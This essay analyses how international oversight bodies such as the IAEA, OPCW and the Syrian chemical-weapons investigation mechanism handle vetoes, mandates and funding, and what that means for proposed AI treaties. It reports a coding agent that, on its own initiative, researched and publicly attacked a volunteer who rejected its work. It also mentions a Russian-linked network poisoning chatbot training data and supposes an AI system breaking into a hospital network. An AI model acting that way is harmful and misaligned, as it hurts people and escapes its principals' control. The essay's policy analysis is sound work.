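In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. They wanted it to be able to inspect systems and require audits. The comparison is attractive because the IAEA can find a state in breach without the Security Council's approval.

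Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty have to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. Under Article XII of the agency's statute, the Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the agency's members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board decides this by a simple majority of the members voting yes or no, and no state has a veto.

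The Board used this procedure on Syria in June 2011. Israel had bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, four years earlier, and the agency had concluded that it was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. The Board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted no but could not block the finding. The yes votes made up 74 per cent of the votes cast, though they came from fewer than half of the Board's members.

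The Security Council then discussed the case and took no action. Any sanctions would have needed a resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

A report from the IAEA Board to the Security Council can lead to sanctions when the Council's permanent members agree. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia and China in favour, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

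The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusual rule that prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions but agreed that they would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A draft to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and the sanctions returned in late September. Even if the draft had received the nine it needed, Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed it. The rule settled what the Council had decided, but Russia and China rejected the outcome as invalid.

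The agency has no end date. Its member states fund it, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A country can still leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

A larger problem with applying the nuclear model to AI is that the agency's inspectors mostly check countries that have promised never to build the weapon, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the leaders, above all the United States and China. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections of civilian sites only voluntarily, and they are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. An AI agency's board could publicly find either country in breach, but if enforcement went through the Council, that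 country could veto the response.

### A treaty run by two countries

The most detailed recent proposal starts with those two countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, and want to stop its development until people know how to make it safe. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

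The draft would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is estimated to have used more than that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. To make these limits possible to check, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

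A technical body would do the monitoring, under an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council would appoint the technical body's head, set policy, adopt the budget and approve "challenge inspections", which are visits to sites of suspected violations. The Council could act only by consensus, and either country could also veto the technical body's decisions.

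Together, these clauses let either country refuse a challenge inspection of its own facilities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the state facing inspection has no vote.

One country could also cut off the technical body's funding by refusing to approve its budget, much as Russia ended the Mechanism by vetoing its renewal. A rule that continued funding during a disagreement would prevent this.

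Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects who has power over AI. Neither country is likely to join a treaty that lets others outvote it on matters it considers vital, and an agreement without either would achieve little. They also argue that fewer members could change the rules faster as the technology develops. Similar reasoning gave the Security Council its permanent members, and it has the same drawback when one of the powerful members is the suspect.

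A deadlock would do less damage under this draft than it did with the Mechanism. If the two countries fail to agree, proposed changes fail, so the limits on training stay in force. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond those limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accused country could not excuse a forbidden training run by demanding complete proof of its purpose, as Lavrov demanded complete proof of violations in Syria.

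The United States and China would also keep monitoring each other. The draft supports their separate efforts to verify compliance, including with satellites and intercepted signals, and provides for "Protective Actions" against dangerous development. If either country refused an inspection, that would itself be a warning, and the other could respond without waiting for the technical body.

That gives each of them a reason not to obstruct inspections lightly. It helps other members less because few have comparable intelligence services. If the technical body stopped working, those members would have to decide whether to believe Washington or Beijing, much as governments had to choose between American and Russian accounts of Ghouta in 2013.

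## How far does the Syrian case apply to AI oversight?

The Syrian case shows what can happen when rival powers share control of an investigating body whose mandate has an end date. It is less useful for understanding how to gather evidence about AI or stop a dangerous system, because companies would hold much of the evidence and someone might have to decide within hours to halt the system.

### What writers on AI have borrowed

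*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) comes closest to the Syrian dispute. It says that states with Security Council vetoes can shield themselves or their allies from referral and sanctions over nuclear violations, and recommends that AI governance include some way to prevent this. The claim is right about sanctions but too broad about referral, since Russia and China could not stop the International Atomic Energy Agency's board from reporting Syria to the Council in 2011.

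Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and proposed an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. They argue that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. Under their proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation. This would help investigations start, but it would be of little use if a state could close the inspectorate by blocking its renewal, as Russia did with the Joint Investigative Mechanism.

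*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a system that borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Serious violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body, and participating states could respond with export controls or cut the violator off from shared computing power. States could take some of these steps without the Security Council, so the proposal is less vulnerable to a veto than the sanctions France and Britain sought over Syria.

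Other writers doubt that older institutions are good models for AI oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports the objections that AI develops faster than institutions respond and that nothing has produced agreement about its danger like that which followed Hiroshima. United Nations University's *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) concludes that nobody could "copy-paste" an existing model, and that a UN body should work on norms and consensus rather than technical regulation.

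Few of these proposals deal with how an AI body or treaty would end. Finke (2026) noted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the question had received little attention. Writers on AI also seem not to have used the end of the Mechanism as a case. The arguments below are therefore inferred from the Syrian record, except those attributed to a named work.

### Where the cases are alike

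Rivals would probably share control of an AI oversight body, as they did with the Mechanism, because an agreement without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading developers. A finding against one of those developers would also embarrass its government, particularly if the government relied on the company's systems for defence.

An AI oversight body would lose its experts at least as quickly as the Mechanism did. An article in War on the Rocks described the Mechanism as the only multilateral arms control body with both expertise in chemical weapons and a mandate to identify who had used them. After it closed, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, ran a project to record its lessons. Such a record can preserve methods but not keep a team together, and the OPCW's replacement team did not start work for 19 months.

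AI specialists would have less reason than weapons inspectors to wait for a mandate to be renewed, because they could earn far more elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI oversight body would struggle to hire such engineers even with a secure mandate, and a yearly threat of closure would make the jobs even less attractive.

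### Where they differ

In the Syrian case, Russia shielded an ally. The United States or China might have to vote on an investigation of its own AI laboratories, which would give it a stronger motive to obstruct. Negotiators could address this with a simple rule that a country under investigation may not vote on its own case. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has such a rule for challenge inspections. That rule would not have saved the Mechanism, because Syria had no seat on the Security Council and Russia would have kept its vote. An AI agreement would also need to cover votes by allies, and it is hard to define an ally in a treaty.

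An AI developer may also control more of the evidence than Syria did. Doctors in a neighbouring country could take blood from victims of the Khan Shaykhun attack without Syria's permission, but the best record of what an AI system did may be a log on its developer's servers. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report incidents promptly and that a government agency then get extensive access to the system. The proposal works badly if the company hides the incident or its government tells it to say nothing.

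Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without the AI company's help. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that fed propaganda into the material used to train chatbots. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors identified the network without data from the AI systems.

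Tampering after collection is easier to detect in digital evidence than in bomb fragments, because an investigator can copy a log exactly and compute a short code from it that will no longer match if anyone changes the copy. This would settle many arguments about custody after the copy was made, but not about whether somebody altered the log beforehand.

Assigning responsibility may be harder for AI than it was for sarin. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions about an AI-initiated cyber operation: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not answer the others, much as tracing the Khan Shaykhun sarin to Syria's stockpile did not identify who had released it. There may also be no commander. In one incident in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a coding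 agent, on its own initiative, researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work.

The two fields also change at different speeds. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Convention's 1997 inspection rules still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The Mechanism typically took about 15 months to attribute an attack. At that pace, an AI body might report on a system that its developer had already replaced. The finding could still matter for compensation or punishment, but it would come too late to prevent harm.

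A halt therefore needs its own procedure. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would restrict AI training, lets the technical body pause a training run as soon as monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. A pause can rest on weaker evidence than an accusation because the body can lift it. Someone has to review the pause quickly, or a company could lose months of work to a false alarm.

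### What each safeguard would cost

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and neither does the Chemical Weapons Convention. An open-ended mandate would have protected the Mechanism in 2017, but it can also keep a body going after its work is done.

Finke prefers a fixed five-year term for a treaty that limits the computing power used in AI training. During that term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke recognises that developers who expected the limits to expire could prepare to race, and that everyone with an interest would know when to lobby. Another weakness is that the treaty would presumably end if the parties could not agree on an extension either, so a country that wanted it to end would only have to refuse to agree.

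*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a better kind of end date for a body that would judge organisations' answers about who controls their AI. The body would dissolve if no laboratory or investment fund had taken part after two years. This rule would close a failed institution without letting one unhappy participant close a working one.

A rule that only a majority could close the Mechanism would also have saved it, as the recount of the 2017 votes showed. But such a rule risks letting a majority use an institution against a minority. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines this problem for AI chips that enforce internationally agreed rules on their users. Every major state would have to sign a change to the rules, but a majority could extend the existing ones, so no single state could demand concessions by threatening to block an extension.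 The paper warns that if majorities could also write new rules, they might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

The same division would suit an investigating body. A majority could keep it running on its existing terms, but expanding its powers would need the consent of all the major states. With two members, as in the first version of the council that Scher and colleagues propose, a majority means both, so neither could close the body alone.

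Members can also close an oversight body by withholding money, so they should settle its funding several years ahead. They would lose some control over waste, and a fixed budget might fall behind the costs of computing and staff. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a levy on participating laboratories and investors, paid into a pooled account that someone else administers. This would stop a laboratory from choosing and paying its own examiner. But if participation is voluntary, a large contributor could still threaten to leave.

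Members could also set the renewal vote for a date well away from any major report. A six-month gap would have removed Russia's stated reason for its October 2017 veto, but Russia would probably have vetoed the renewal anyway. One drawback is that members might renew a mandate just before learning of a serious mistake. Investigators also cannot control when incidents happen, and they should not delay an urgent finding to protect their own jobs.

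Copying evidence to a second custodian is worth doing even if all the other safeguards fail. The draft by Scher and colleagues largely does this by giving both the United States and China everything the technical body receives, so neither could destroy the only copy. But more copies mean more chances to leak trade secrets or the model itself. The draft also includes a promise to protect whistleblowers' identities, which is hard to reconcile with giving all information to the two governments whistleblowers are most likely to accuse. An independent archive with sealed witness files would be safer.

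Naming a fallback body in advance could shorten a gap like the one that followed the Mechanism's closure. The fallback body would need legal powers and a right of access, or it would inherit little more than the files. Keeping a reserve team ready costs money, and members may do less to defend the main body if they know another will take over.

The last option is a cautious default that keeps restrictions in place during a disagreement. The rule that restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 was such a default, which negotiators designed to prevent a veto, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes how the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months.

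Scher and colleagues apply this principle to their main limits on training but not to emergency changes. The technical body's head could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either country could therefore restore the old limits by withholding its approval, even if new evidence showed that they were dangerously loose. Letting the tighter limits stand by default would be safer, but one official's mistaken judgement could then last longer.

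A country can also exploit a cautious default. Under the chip proposal, chips would lock if their rules were not renewed. A country that had secretly found a way around the locks could refuse to sign the renewal, disabling everyone else's chips while it kept using its own. To prevent this, the proposal would let a majority extend the old rules.

### Would the great powers join?

The most serious objection is that the United States and China will not join a body they cannot stop, and could leave if they did join. Russia might never have voted for the Mechanism in 2015 without an end date or a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also expects major states to insist on a veto over new rules.

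The treaty on cluster munitions supports the objection. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) describe how a group of states left a forum paralysed by vetoes and held their own negotiations, in which voting was allowed. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories, but they do not include the United States, Russia or China. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons because the treaty has still made using cluster munitions more damaging to a government's reputation. This reasoning is weaker for advanced AI, because a coalition without the United States and China could set standards but could not inspect most of the laboratories that matter.

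The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence against the objection. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined it, although none has a veto at the OPCW. SIPRI's *Strengthening Global Regimes* (2020) stresses that its obligations apply equally to every member. Russia lost the 2018 vote on attribution but remained in the convention. Still, giving up chemical weapons was a smaller sacrifice for the great powers than limiting AI might be. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states were less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

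Fear of losing a race could also keep rivals in an agreement. The paper on chip guarantees models a state that values winning at 1.5 times the existing balance of power and has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it cheats first. If the existing balance is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, cheating is worth 1.125, which is better than staying in the agreement. With a 10 per cent chance that the race ends in a catastrophe worth −1, the value of cheating falls to about 0.91, and staying is better. If a catastrophe is no worse than losing, cheating is worth 1.01 and is still slightly better than staying. The score for catastrophe is an assumption added here, and the result depends heavily on it. Leaders who do not believe that a race could end in disaster have little reason to accept an oversight body they cannot block.

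Withdrawal is a weakness, though slower than a veto. Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on how fast a company can build a large data centre. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips under supervision. The longer period is better for attribution, because the Mechanism's fastest finding came six months after the attack. Under Finke's terms, a country under suspicion could leave before a similar inquiry finished. Even twelve months would have been long enough for only one of the Mechanism's six attributions.

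A notice period cannot force a great power to cooperate. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, before the treaty expired in February 2026. But an announced withdrawal at least warns other countries and gives investigators time to publish what they know.

The most promising compromise for AI oversight is to let powerful states keep a veto over penalties but not over investigation or publication. Russia accepted roughly that bargain in 2015 but did not keep to it, so the compromise may not last unless members settle the investigators' mandate and funding at the start.

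### An accusation in the last month

Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital network in Country B. On 1 June an international attribution body reports that the system belongs to a laboratory in Country A. The body has not established who deployed the system or whether anyone ordered the attack. The laboratory says somebody stole access to the system. The body's current mandate ends on 1 July.

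In the first design, the oversight body needs a new mandate, which any major member can veto, and its emergency orders expire after 30 days unless all the major members extend them. In the second, the body continues unless a majority closes it, and its emergency orders stay in force until a majority lifts them. It also has funding for the next two years and sends copies of its evidence to an independent archive.

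| Date | Mandate needs renewal | Body continues by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Body publishes its finding and suspends the system | Same |
| 8 June | Country A wants to study the report before discussing renewal | Country A asks for a review of the methods |
| 20 June | Investigators start accepting other jobs | Investigators request the laboratory's access logs |
| 1 July | Country A vetoes renewal; the body closes and the suspension lapses | No renewal vote takes place; the suspension remains |
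| 1 September | The laboratory's routine deletion removes the logs | Body reports what the logs contained, or that Country A withheld them |

In both cases, Country A can legitimately ask whether the report relied on secret intelligence or confused the system's owner with the attacker. The first design lets Country A use those questions to end the inquiry, as Russia did, but the second requires it to pursue them while the inquiry continues.

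The second design does not guarantee an answer. Country A could refuse to hand over the logs, order the laboratory to ignore the suspension, or give notice that it is leaving the agreement. The archive could preserve only what investigators had already obtained. But other countries would have an official record of the refusal and could decide whether to restrict the laboratory's access to their chips or markets.

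If the laboratory is telling the truth, the continuing suspension is unfair, which is a good reason to require a review within days. But closing the body would also hurt an innocent laboratory, because the accusation of 1 June would remain public and nobody would have the authority to examine the logs that could clear the laboratory.
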